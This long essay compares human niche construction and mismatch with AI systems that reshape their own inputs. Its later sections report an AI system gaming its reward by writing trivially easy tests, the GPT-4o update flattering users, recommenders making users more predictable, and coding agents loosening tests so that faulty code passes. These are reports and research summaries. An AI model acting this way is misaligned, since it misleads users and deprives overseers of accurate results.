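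The things people build can also change what they want. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (2018) points out that culture can create the standards by which people improve later inventions, as cars created a demand for better rubber tyres. Competition for status also creates new wants. Yong and Kanazawa describe social media influencers who rent a studio built to look like the inside of a private jet. Once many people can fake a sign of wealth, it no longer impresses anyone, and they need a new one. Cheaper signs of status cannot raise everyone's rank in the way that cheaper food can feed everyone, because one person can rise in rank only if someone else falls.

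### How harmful customs spread

Harmful practices can also spread where nobody is selling anything. Boyd and colleagues see this as a drawback that comes with the benefits of cultural learning. To benefit from a practice such as resting cassava, people must be willing to follow custom over their own judgement. The same willingness leads them to adopt any common practice that is not obviously false or harmful.

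A bias too weak to detect in one person can make a false belief common. Suppose that 2 per cent of people who hear a true claim about a food pass on a false version, while 1 per cent of those who hear the false version correct it. A researcher who tested 100 people would hardly notice. But the false version spreads until the two flows balance, when its share is

2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 67 per cent.

The share of people who hold the belief rises from zero to 36 per cent after 25 rounds of retelling and 63 per cent after 100. Boyd and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that show this pattern when each person learns from the one before, and suggest that it helps explain widespread beliefs in ghosts.

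Copying admired people can drive a custom to extremes. Boyd and colleagues compare this with runaway sexual selection, in which females' preference for showy plumage and the plumage itself reinforce each other, so both increase (*Evolving the Anthropocene*). Similarly, young people may copy a famous mountaineer's habits and learn to admire mountaineers, so the next generation has to take greater risks to stand out.

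*Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand* (Barrett and Armstrong, 2023) gives cycles of revenge as another example. A family that does not avenge a killing may look weak and invite another attack. Each family does what is safest given how the others behave, but all would be safer if the custom ended.

Creanza, Fogarty and Feldman (2012), in *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating*, show how one custom can allow another to spread even though the second reduces fitness. In their model, a trait T lowers the number of surviving children by an amount that depends on a second trait, N. In one example, T reduces fitness by 20 per cent in people who have N and by 60 per cent in people who do not. Children learn both traits from their parents. If only one parent has T, the child adopts it 65 per cent of the time on average, perhaps because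 T is more attractive or easier to learn than the alternative.

While T is rare, nearly everyone who has it marries someone who does not. If half of the children in such families took it up, T would hold steady apart from its cost. At 65 per cent, it grows by a factor of 0.65 ÷ 0.5 = 1.3 before the cost. Its growth per generation is therefore

1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 where everyone has N, and 1.3 × 0.4 = 0.52 where nobody does.

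The custom soon dies out unless people have trait N. If they do, it spreads by 4 per cent a generation until everyone has it, and everyone then has 20 per cent lower fitness than people without the custom. The outcome depends on how common N and the custom are at the start, so two societies with the same tastes and abilities can end up with different customs.

*Runaway cultural niche construction* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2011) models a feedback between cultural practices and genes. In its simulations, a practice changes local resources in a way that favours a genetic trait. Because the practice and the trait tend to occur in the same places, the practice can spread along with the trait even if the practice reduces the fitness of people who adopt it. Genes for better cultural learning sometimes spread in the same way. Depletion can drive a similar cycle, according to *The Anthropocene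 condition*. People who hunt their favourite prey until it is scarce need techniques for catching other species, and those techniques deplete more species.

Ways of learning that work well in stable conditions can fail when conditions change. In a 2009 model by Hal Whitehead and Peter Richerson, long stable periods favour people who copy the majority, and people who learn for themselves become rare. When a large change comes, too few of these independent learners remain to discover a response, and the population can collapse.

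These models show that harmful culture can spread and last, but not how often it does. T spreads in Creanza and colleagues' example only because they chose a transmission advantage large enough to outweigh its harm. Laland and Brown already accept that some harmful customs spread, so the important question is how common these customs are, which nobody has measured.

### Population growth as evidence

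Laland and Brown base their case that people are well adapted on the growth of the world's population, which they call an "overwhelmingly compelling fact". They argue that if most modern behaviour were maladaptive, the population should shrink. Instead, it grew rapidly only after people gave up hunting and gathering, the way of life to which they are supposedly best suited. Even in rich countries with small families, Laland and Brown saw roughly stable populations, without the large declines they would expect from seriously maladaptive behaviour. They wrote in 2006 that no global decline was expected "for the foreseeable future".

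Forecasters now expect the world's population to peak this century. The UN's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put global fertility at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 around 1990, and found that the population had already peaked in 63 countries and areas. The UN's main forecast is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. Down To Earth's *There'll be 700 million fewer people by the end of this century* reports that the UN estimates an 80 per cent chance of a peak this century, up from 30 per cent a decade earlier. If fertility falls faster than the UN expects, the population could start to decline in the early 2060s, as Buchholz (2026) notes in *Global population growth is slowing*.

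In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick forecast an even earlier population peak, in 2056. Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) reports their finding that the world's women are no longer having enough children to replace their own generation. The Chinese news report *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (红星新闻, 2026) gives their estimates of about 2.2 births per woman or fewer in 2026 and a peak of 9 billion people. Replacement takes about 2.1 births per woman where few children die and somewhat more where many do, so a world average of 2.2 can be too low.

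Fertility is a better guide to present behaviour than population growth, which continues for decades after fertility falls. India's fertility is already below replacement, but its population will probably grow until the mid-2060s because so many Indians are young. Almost a fifth of countries, including China, South Korea, Italy and Spain, have fewer than 1.4 births per woman, according to Newser's *World population will peak in 2080*. At 1.4 births, two-thirds of the replacement level of 2.1, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before. Without immigration, such a population eventually halves about every 50 years. Laland and Brown thought this kind of decline would show maladaptive behaviour.

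### Why people have fewer children

Yong and Kanazawa attribute very low fertility partly to mismatch. People evolved to compete for status in small groups. In large, unequal cities they see far more rivals, feel they have not yet achieved enough, and put off having children. This explanation fits the expensive, competitive cities of East Asia better than it fits the wider trend. According to 红星新闻, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found fertility trending downward in 219 countries and areas, including poor and religious ones, and the recent decline also extends to less educated people. Other explanations include fewer childhood deaths, longer schooling, women's paid work and contraception, which often arrive together.

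Niche construction theorists have their own explanations for fertility decline. In models that Laland and Brown cite, education spreads through a population and changes the conditions in which people learn how many children to want. Small families can then become normal even though they reduce fitness. Such a model may explain the decline well, but the niche construction in it lowers fitness, which weakens the claim that niche construction usually raises fitness.

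In 2006, Laland and Brown said that, with notable exceptions, nobody had shown that modern behaviour had lost its link with reproductive success. Parents might have fewer children so that they can invest more in each and have more descendants later. This investment can raise fitness only if the children go on to have more children than they otherwise would. Where fertility stays at 1.4 births per woman, any such gain is too small to stop each generation from being much smaller than the last.

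Falling fertility is therefore evidence against Laland and Brown's general claim by the standard of fitness, but it does not show that people are worse off. Many couples want few children, and many women are healthier and freer for having fewer. Population growth did not show that people were well off either. A population can grow despite a mismatch with sugar if vaccines save more people than sugar kills. If defenders of mismatch dismiss population growth because fitness differs from welfare, they cannot treat low fertility as proof of harm.

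### Harms that fall on other people

Li Junhua, a UN under-secretary-general, called the prospect of a smaller population "a hopeful sign" because lower total consumption could reduce pressure on the environment. Laland and Brown themselves say that the success of human populations is a basic cause of overexploitation. In one of their examples, logging brings companies profit and gives families wooden houses, but the golden lion tamarins that lived in the forest dwindle.

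Climate change is a much larger example. People who burn coal, oil and gas get heat and transport immediately, while much of the damage falls on people in other countries or not yet born. Barrett and Armstrong note that the United States and other rich countries have contributed most to the problem, and that formerly colonised nations suffer many of the worst effects.

A simple example with 100 equal countries shows why emitters may carry on even if they understand the damage. Cutting emissions costs a country 1 unit and brings benefits worth 5 units, spread evenly over all 100 countries. A country that cuts alone gets back 0.05 units, so it loses 0.95. If all of them cut, each gains 5 − 1 = 4. But a country that does not cut still benefits from the others' cuts, so it always ends up 1 unit ahead of those that cut.

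Copying the successful makes this problem worse, because the most successful country is one that left the others to deal with it. The slow harms of tobacco and cassava are different, because people who discover them can protect themselves by changing what they do. People living in 2100, by contrast, cannot refuse to buy today's products or vote against today's governments.

Some theorists of cultural evolution argue that competition between groups favours customs that help the whole group. Barrett and Armstrong reply that this happens only in special circumstances, and is especially unlikely with climate change, because countries that cut emissions share the benefit with their rivals. They call the hope that culture will solve the problem without planning "Panglossian", after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believes that everything is for the best. They argue for structural interventions, which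 change the rules under which countries and companies compete.

Institutions can fail too. Under carbon offset programmes, companies pay for projects that are supposed to reduce emissions elsewhere. Barrett and Armstrong cite evidence that these programmes have issued too many credits for projects that did not really reduce emissions. Each credit is a proxy for a reduction, and sellers earn money from it whether or not the reduction happens.

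The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, worked much better. It restricted trade with countries that did not join, so they could not profit from others' restraint, and manufacturers could sell substitutes. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. Greenhouse gases are harder to control because they come from farming and most energy use. But if clean energy becomes cheaper than coal, a country saves money by cutting emissions even if it acts alone, and copying successful countries begins to reduce emissions. The price of solar power has fallen a long way toward that point, though government subsidies paid for much of its early development.

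The usual definition of mismatch fits climate change awkwardly. With sugar, the person who has the appetite also suffers the harm. But when one person's liking for comfort leads to emissions, the person whose body cannot cope with a heatwave may be someone else. Yong and Kanazawa count environmental damage as mismatch only where it affects people's ability to pass on genes, including genes they share with relatives. A researcher can describe the victim's poor tolerance of heat as a mismatch, but this does not explain why the emissions continue.

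### What the two camps still dispute

Agreeing that people make their own surroundings leaves open how many unrepaired harms a society has at any time. Suppose that new inventions cause c harms a decade, that each harm lasts d decades before people repair it, and that each repair causes r new harms on average. If r is below 1, the number of unrepaired harms settles at

c × d ÷ (1 − r).

Suppose a society gains two new harms a decade and takes four decades to repair each one. It will have 8 unrepaired harms at a time if repairs cause no further trouble, and 16 if every second repair creates a new harm. If each repair creates one or more new harms on average, the number grows without limit. Laland and Brown in effect claim that people repair harms quickly and that few repairs create new ones. Yong and Kanazawa's never-ending cycle requires each repair to create at least one new harm on average.

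The evidence on r favours Laland and Brown for harms with a single known cause, since adding niacin to flour and removing trans fat did not create problems as large as the ones they solved. The evidence on d is less favourable. Halving smoking in the United States took 39 years, and obesity has barely begun to fall. Nobody has good figures for c, but if invention speeds up, repairs must speed up too to keep the number of harms steady. The formula also counts a mild harm the same as a deadly one. A full comparison would need an agreed standard for weighing harms, which the two camps lack.

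When people's changes to their environment cause problems, Laland and Brown expect them to solve these mostly by making further changes. Yong and Kanazawa instead suggest using less technology where possible, but admit that this is hard for one person. Someone who leaves social media while their friends stay may lose touch with them, which means many people would have to leave together.

The two camps also presume different things about new products. Laland and Brown's presumption is safer for tools whose faults users notice at once and can avoid. For products that people buy for pleasure and that cause harm later or to others, the history of tobacco, industrial food and fossil fuels better supports Yong and Kanazawa's.

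## How a learning system can change its own inputs

Machine learning systems can also change the conditions they will later face. A news site's recommender learns from past clicks which articles people like, but its recommendations affect who comes back to the site and what they want to read next. Most machine learning theory leaves this effect out.

### Why training assumes fixed inputs

Developers usually train a model on one set of examples and test it on another. The test score is a good guide to performance in use only if the examples resemble the deployment distribution, the mix of users, requests and situations the model encounters once deployed. The standard theory therefore assumes that all examples, past and future, are independent draws from one unchanging source. Lewontin objected to a similar picture of evolution, in which organisms adapt to an environment they do not affect.

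A learning system's inputs can change for outside reasons, as when a model trained on summer data to predict car crashes is first used in snow. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* (ADS) for changes caused by the system's own outputs. ADS can change who the users are. A site that recommends inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. ADS can also change what the same users want, since people who have seen a fake news story once tend to find it more believable afterwards.

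Some systems are meant to cause auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), a change in their own inputs. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so fewer crashes follow its warnings than if drivers ignored them. In medicine, the same kind of effect could be dangerous. One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because doctors had treated such patients more aggressively. If doctors trusted the model and treated these patients less aggressively, more of them would become seriously ill and some could die.

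### Hidden incentives

If developers score a recommender on how well it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict, for instance by driving away the people whose clicks are hardest to guess. Krueger and colleagues regard the second way as cheating, but developers can't tell the two apart from the score alone.

An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the score. It is *revealed* if the training method would lead the learner to that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. An incentive is *hidden* if it is present but not revealed. For example, a model could get a perfect test score by memorising the test answers, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training.

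Hiding an incentive does not prevent the behaviour it would encourage. A recommender with no incentive to drive users away may still do so by accident. The training method hides the incentive, so a developer who changes that method can reveal the incentive without changing how the system is scored.

### A prediction test with a shortcut

Krueger and colleagues devised a simple task to check for this. At each step, the learner guesses two numbers that vary randomly around 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step.

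Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1 and the cost is the sum of the squared errors. A learner that always guesses 0 pays, on average,

1 + 1 = 2

a step. One that always guesses just above 0.5 for the second number pays about

0 + (1 + 0.5²) = 1.25,

except at the first step, which costs 2.25 because the first number is still varying. Over ten steps the honest learner pays 20 and the other about 13.5.

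Learners trained in the ordinary way passed the test by keeping their second guess close to 0. Ordinary training adjusts each guess to reduce the error at the current step, and guessing 0.5 increases that error. Guessing 0.5 reduces the error one step later, but the training doesn't take this into account.

Adding *population-based training* often made learners fail. This method trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of the best-scoring 20 per cent. A learner whose second guess happens to drift above 0.5 soon has smaller errors than its rivals, so the method copies it. Learners failed more often when copying was frequent and when populations were large, probably because large populations contain more unusual learners. Natural selection can favour dam-building in the same way, even if no beaver foresees the pond.

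### A learner that plays its past self

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, for these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

A learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a whole point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to care only about the current reward, so a learner passes the test by defecting. Cooperation would usually be the better outcome, but here it means the learner gives up reward now to improve its own later conditions, which the setting should prevent.

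Again, ordinary training passed and population-based training often failed. It failed even when copying took place after every step, so looking further ahead cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that population-based training also exploits a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to have a higher reward, and the method copies it.

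Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes kept returning to cooperation even without copying, although it was set to ignore future rewards. It kept an average of the rewards that had followed each action and usually chose the action with the higher average. In a long run of cooperation, cooperating earns 0. If the learner switches to defection, it gains half a point once and then loses half a point each time, until the average for defection falls and it goes back to cooperating. This happened in three of the five runs described in most detail, and in 10 of 30 altogether. It happened only when the researchers gave the learner a false record of defecting twice in a row and then started it as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The failure depends on these starting conditions, but it shows that setting a learner to ignore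 the future does not guarantee that it will act that way.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices something to improve its surroundings, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with copying after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

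### A simulated news site

The third experiment models a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. If users of that type like the top article, they become more likely to return. Seeing it also makes them slightly more interested in articles of the same type. The recommender's score is how accurately it predicts clicks.

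With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the user base and users' interests shifted faster, and interests changed more overall. A better recommender might shift its users faster simply because it shows them more of what they like, so the researchers also compared learners at the same accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, users changed more with population-based training. Below that level they changed less, perhaps because weak learners cannot find the shortcut.

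Context swapping did not work here. It made little difference to the shift under population-based training, and it slowed learning under ordinary training. Once the copies of the site have drifted apart, a recommender that suits the users of one copy does not suit the users of another. Context swapping therefore needs environments that stay similar, and different groups of real users may not.

These toy environments show that changing the training method can be enough to make a learner exploit its influence. The shortcut is so easy that a learner that misses it probably has no incentive to find it, whereas in a complicated setting it might just lack the ability. But the environments can't show how common the problem is in real products. Krueger and colleagues built the shift in users into their news site, and their results hold only if the user base starts out evenly mixed and changes faster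 than interests do.

Still, companies can select among learning systems without a special algorithm. Suppose a company tries several recommenders on separate groups of users and keeps the one that predicts clicks best after a month. This choice would favour a recommender that had made its users more predictable, even if each recommender had learned only from the immediate click.

### Short-sighted training for language models

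*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applied short-sighted training to language models. The method rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, judged without seeing what the action led to. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its reward depended partly on passing its own tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivially easy tests. Under the short-sighted method, it received a lower reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests.

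Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their model of the training process, an agent has no incentive to control its later states or rewards. It can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action, or to flatter a user in a single reply. The method may also prevent agents from learning good plans that the overseer does not understand. The researchers tested it only in simplified settings, two of them only two steps long, and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025. The proof covers only training, so a developer who chose among the finished agents by their long-run results could bring the incentive back.

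### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the wider problem a mathematical form. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that expects a borrower to default, for example, charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They measure a model by its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

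Here θ stands for the model's settings, ℓ is the error on a single case z, E means the average, and D(θ) is the data that appear once people use that model. In ordinary machine learning D is fixed, but here the settings affect both the model's predictions and the cases it makes them on.

A model is *stable* if it has the lowest possible error on the data it produces, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. It is *optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of any model, where performative risk is a model's error on the data that the same model produces.

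Suppose a site has two equally common kinds of video. When both are equally prominent, users click on 70 per cent of the first kind and 30 per cent of the second. The site gives more prominence to videos that it expects to do well. Each percentage point that a prediction lies above 50 therefore adds 0.2 points to the true click rate, and each point below 50 takes 0.2 away. For the first kind of video, Perdomo and colleagues' formulas give:

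| Model | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the site used predictions | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The results for the second kind mirror these. Retraining raises the prediction from 70 to 74, then to 74.8 and 74.96, approaching 75. The optimal model overstates the click rate by more than six points but has the smallest average error, because overstating the rate makes users' behaviour more one-sided and so easier to predict.

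In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) consider the optimal model typically more desirable because its error is lower. They add that it is harder to find, because checking that a model is stable requires only the data it produces, while checking that it is optimal requires comparing it with every alternative. But whether lower error is desirable depends on how the model achieves it. The optimal video model does so by changing users, which Krueger and colleagues want to avoid. Population-based training pushes learners towards the optimal model because it scores them on data they have helped to produce, while ordinary retraining leads towards the stable one.

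### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if the error measure is well behaved and

ρ = ε × β ÷ γ

is less than 1. The sensitivity, ε, measures how much the data change when the model changes, while β and γ describe the shape of the error measure. Each retraining then shrinks the remaining gap to at most ρ times its previous size. In the video example, the gap shrinks to a fifth each time.

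With stronger influence, a stable model can be very hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model to within a similarly small error can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists doubt that either can be done efficiently.

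A stable model may also not exist. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example that a collision alarm can illustrate. Suppose a car will crash unless the driver brakes, and the driver brakes whenever the model puts the chance of a crash at 50 per cent or more. If the model predicts a crash, the driver brakes and no crash happens. After retraining on that outcome, the model predicts safety, so the driver does not brake and the car crashes. The model keeps alternating between the two predictions each time it is retrained.

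Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by letting a developer switch at random among several models. They consider learning methods that, over time, do almost as well as the best single model would have done on the same data. The mixture of models such a method produces is always close to stable, no matter how people respond.

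Stability of this kind does not guarantee a good result. A stable mixture for the collision alarm would predict a chance of a crash just above 50 per cent half of the time and just below it the other half. No fixed prediction would have a smaller error on the resulting data, but half of the cars would crash. A useful alarm would sound every time and prevent every crash, but it would have the worst possible score for accuracy.

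Finding a stable mixture also requires a developer to release models and watch how people react. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) greatly reduced the number of releases needed for a precise result. That number still grows roughly in proportion to the number of settings in the model, and they suggest a large platform might manage only a few dozen releases a year. Their guarantee also assumes a bowl-shaped error measure, which large neural networks do not have.

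Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong influence. Suppose that clicks depend partly on a video's quality, f*, which the model cannot change, and partly on the model's own prediction, f. In the simplest case, each retraining gives

new f = α × f* + β × f,

where α and β are now the strengths of the two effects. If quality accounts for 10 per cent of a click and the site's own ranking for 90 per cent, the prediction moves a tenth of the way towards quality each time, and 22 rounds remove about 90 per cent of the initial error. When β is 1 or more, this no longer works by itself, but a large enough penalty on extreme predictions makes retraining settle again. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that such penalties can eliminate the solutions worth finding. In Hardt's simplest case, the penalty changes the size of the predictions but leaves the ranking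 of the videos intact.

That ranking is reliable only if prominence helps all videos equally; otherwise, a slightly worse video can end up first. Hardt's argument also depends on there being something the model does not influence, but on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, even users' interests depend on what the recommender has shown them.

The same mathematics applies to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If a tenth of each new training set is fresh human text, an ideal learner's remaining error falls by a tenth each round. If it learns only from its own output, it never improves. Real learners can get worse, because they may gradually lose rare words and ideas.

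Missing data can also distort retraining. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on observed outcomes can undermine the guarantee of reaching a stable model. They propose planning for the worst plausible outcome among the unobserved cases, which keeps the model within a known distance of the stable one.

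*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that seasons, new policies and markets change the data at the same time as the model does. A developer who sees users' behaviour change therefore cannot assume that the model caused it. Testing a new model on old records does not show the cause either, because those records contain only the requests and clicks that earlier models helped to produce.

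## AI systems in use and the limits of the human comparison

Randomised experiments can separate a system's influence on its users from the effects of seasons, news and other simultaneous changes. Researchers have run several on recommenders and chatbots since 2022. The evidence on recycled training data comes mostly from small models and mathematical proofs. Research on agents that edit their own surroundings relies more on argument than on measurement.

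### Recommenders and real users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, pointed out that a recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement can gain by moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. In their experiments with simulated users, long-run training made users' tastes converge, and training for immediate engagement did so to a lesser degree. They judged each recommender by how far it moved tastes from where random recommendations would have left them. On this measure, the long-run recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the one trained for immediate engagement, which scored 40 per cent worse than one penalised for shifting tastes. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice.

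*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a 2022 experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once they had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Only 18 per cent of the first group received a clip, against 2 per cent of the second, yet the first group's night-time use was 14.75 per cent higher that week. Eight weeks later it was still 3.6 per cent higher.

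Luo and colleagues think some users already liked celebrity videos, but the recommender had rarely shown them any and so had little evidence of this. The clips supplied that evidence, and the feed changed. The share of videos about games, for example, rose by about 4 per cent of its previous level, and the share about books fell by 2.4 per cent. Habit may also have contributed, because total use of the app returned to normal after about six weeks while night-time use stayed up, as if people had moved some of their viewing to the night. However, time spent on live streams, which this ranking does not control, did not change.

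Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a clearer change in the users themselves. In 2023 they paid 4,965 Americans to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Party loyalty and hostility between parties did not change.

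Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues explain this partly by the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off, much as a beaver's dam can remain after the beaver has gone. The main results come from about 1,200 people who had chosen a setting that most users don't change, so others might respond differently.

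Neither experiment tests Carroll and colleagues' specific worry that recommenders make people easier to satisfy or predict. Companies' own trials may not settle the question either. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) warns that a recommender adapts during a trial, so the measured effect can differ from the effect of a full release.

### Chatbots trained on approval

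In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery.

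The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The correction was fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Milder flattery is common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

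In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. Those who had the flattering one rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The researchers measured intentions after a single conversation, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

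Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. In their study, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. But people's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People did not find these versions more helpful, and the month of use had no detectable benefit for their mental or social health.

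A chatbot's warmth works as a proxy reward. Warm people are usually willing to help, but a developer can make a chatbot warmer without making it more helpful. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later. Warmth adds to a chatbot's appeal only up to a point, because users preferred moderate warmth to the most intense kind.

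OpenAI's account describes how ratings changed a model, and Cheng and Kirk and their colleagues show that models changed the people who used them. These are different parts of a loop, but nobody has yet followed one system through all of it, from changed users to the ratings they give and the model trained on those ratings.

### Model-written text in training data

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. *Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys this research, describes such models as forgetting the true distribution of the data, a failure known as model collapse.

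A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose each model learns the average and variance of some feature of text from 100 examples, then writes the examples for its successor. Because it measures spread around the average of its own sample, its estimate of the variance is on average 1 per cent too low. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent of the original, and it goes on falling. Adding fresh human examples to every round stops the fall:

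| Human share of each training set | Average variance left in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 10% | 95% |

Proofs for more general cases give similar results. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replace real data, but adds that keeping even 1 per cent real data changes this result. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that training settles into a stable range once the ratio of human to synthetic data passes a threshold.

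*Context Collapse* also cites a seemingly contradictory proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can halt progress. The conflict arises partly because researchers define collapse differently. Some mean that models get worse every round. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model can be both stable and collapsed. In the example above, with 1 per cent human text, the variance stops falling, but a third of it is permanently lost.

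Developers can also limit what one model passes to the next. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), researchers start each round from the same base model and train it on all the data checked so far, so a new model does not start with its predecessor's faults. Commercial models have kept improving while model-written text has spread across the web, which suggests that such precautions have been enough. These precautions may become harder to maintain, since *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the pool of available training data is shrinking.

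### Agents that edit their own workplace

A coding agent can change its later inputs without retraining. It writes functions, tests and notes into a project, and the next agent reads them before it starts work. If one agent loosens a test so that faulty code passes, later agents inherit that test.

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, apply niche construction to this process and argue that coding agents reshape the codebases they later work on. They do not measure how much this happens or whether it helps. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, argues more broadly that models help build the world their successors must represent, because they write text that enters later training data and code that becomes infrastructure. Dalla Riva's experiments instead test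 whether small models trained on translations of books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* keep different languages apart. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) argues that people's beliefs shape which beliefs they encounter next, and that algorithms that choose what people see intensify this effect.

One experiment isolates niche construction, though in simulated creatures and not in working AI systems. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) describes creatures that use a little energy to release a chemical into their surroundings. In a sham version, they used the energy but released nothing. After 50,000 generations in each of 20 runs, behaviour was equally complex in both versions, so the altered surroundings had made no difference. This may be because the creatures had a very limited genetic code.

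The same design would suit coding agents. Researchers could let agents work on two copies of a project, keep one copy's edits and discard the other's after every task, and see which agents do better on later tasks. No one appears to have published such a study.

### People and AI systems compared

| | People | AI systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost of a bad change? | Often the builders, sometimes neighbours or descendants | Users and bystanders, and the developer if they complain or leave |
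| What selects the next generation? | Survival and reproduction for genes, copying for culture | Training scores, then a developer's decision to release |
| What do later generations inherit? | Genes, know-how and altered surroundings | Model settings, training data, code and altered users |
| Who can correct the result? | The people affected, if they notice and have the means | Mainly the developer |
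| How fast? | Decades for smoking, millennia for digesting milk | Days for the system, longer for some effects on users |

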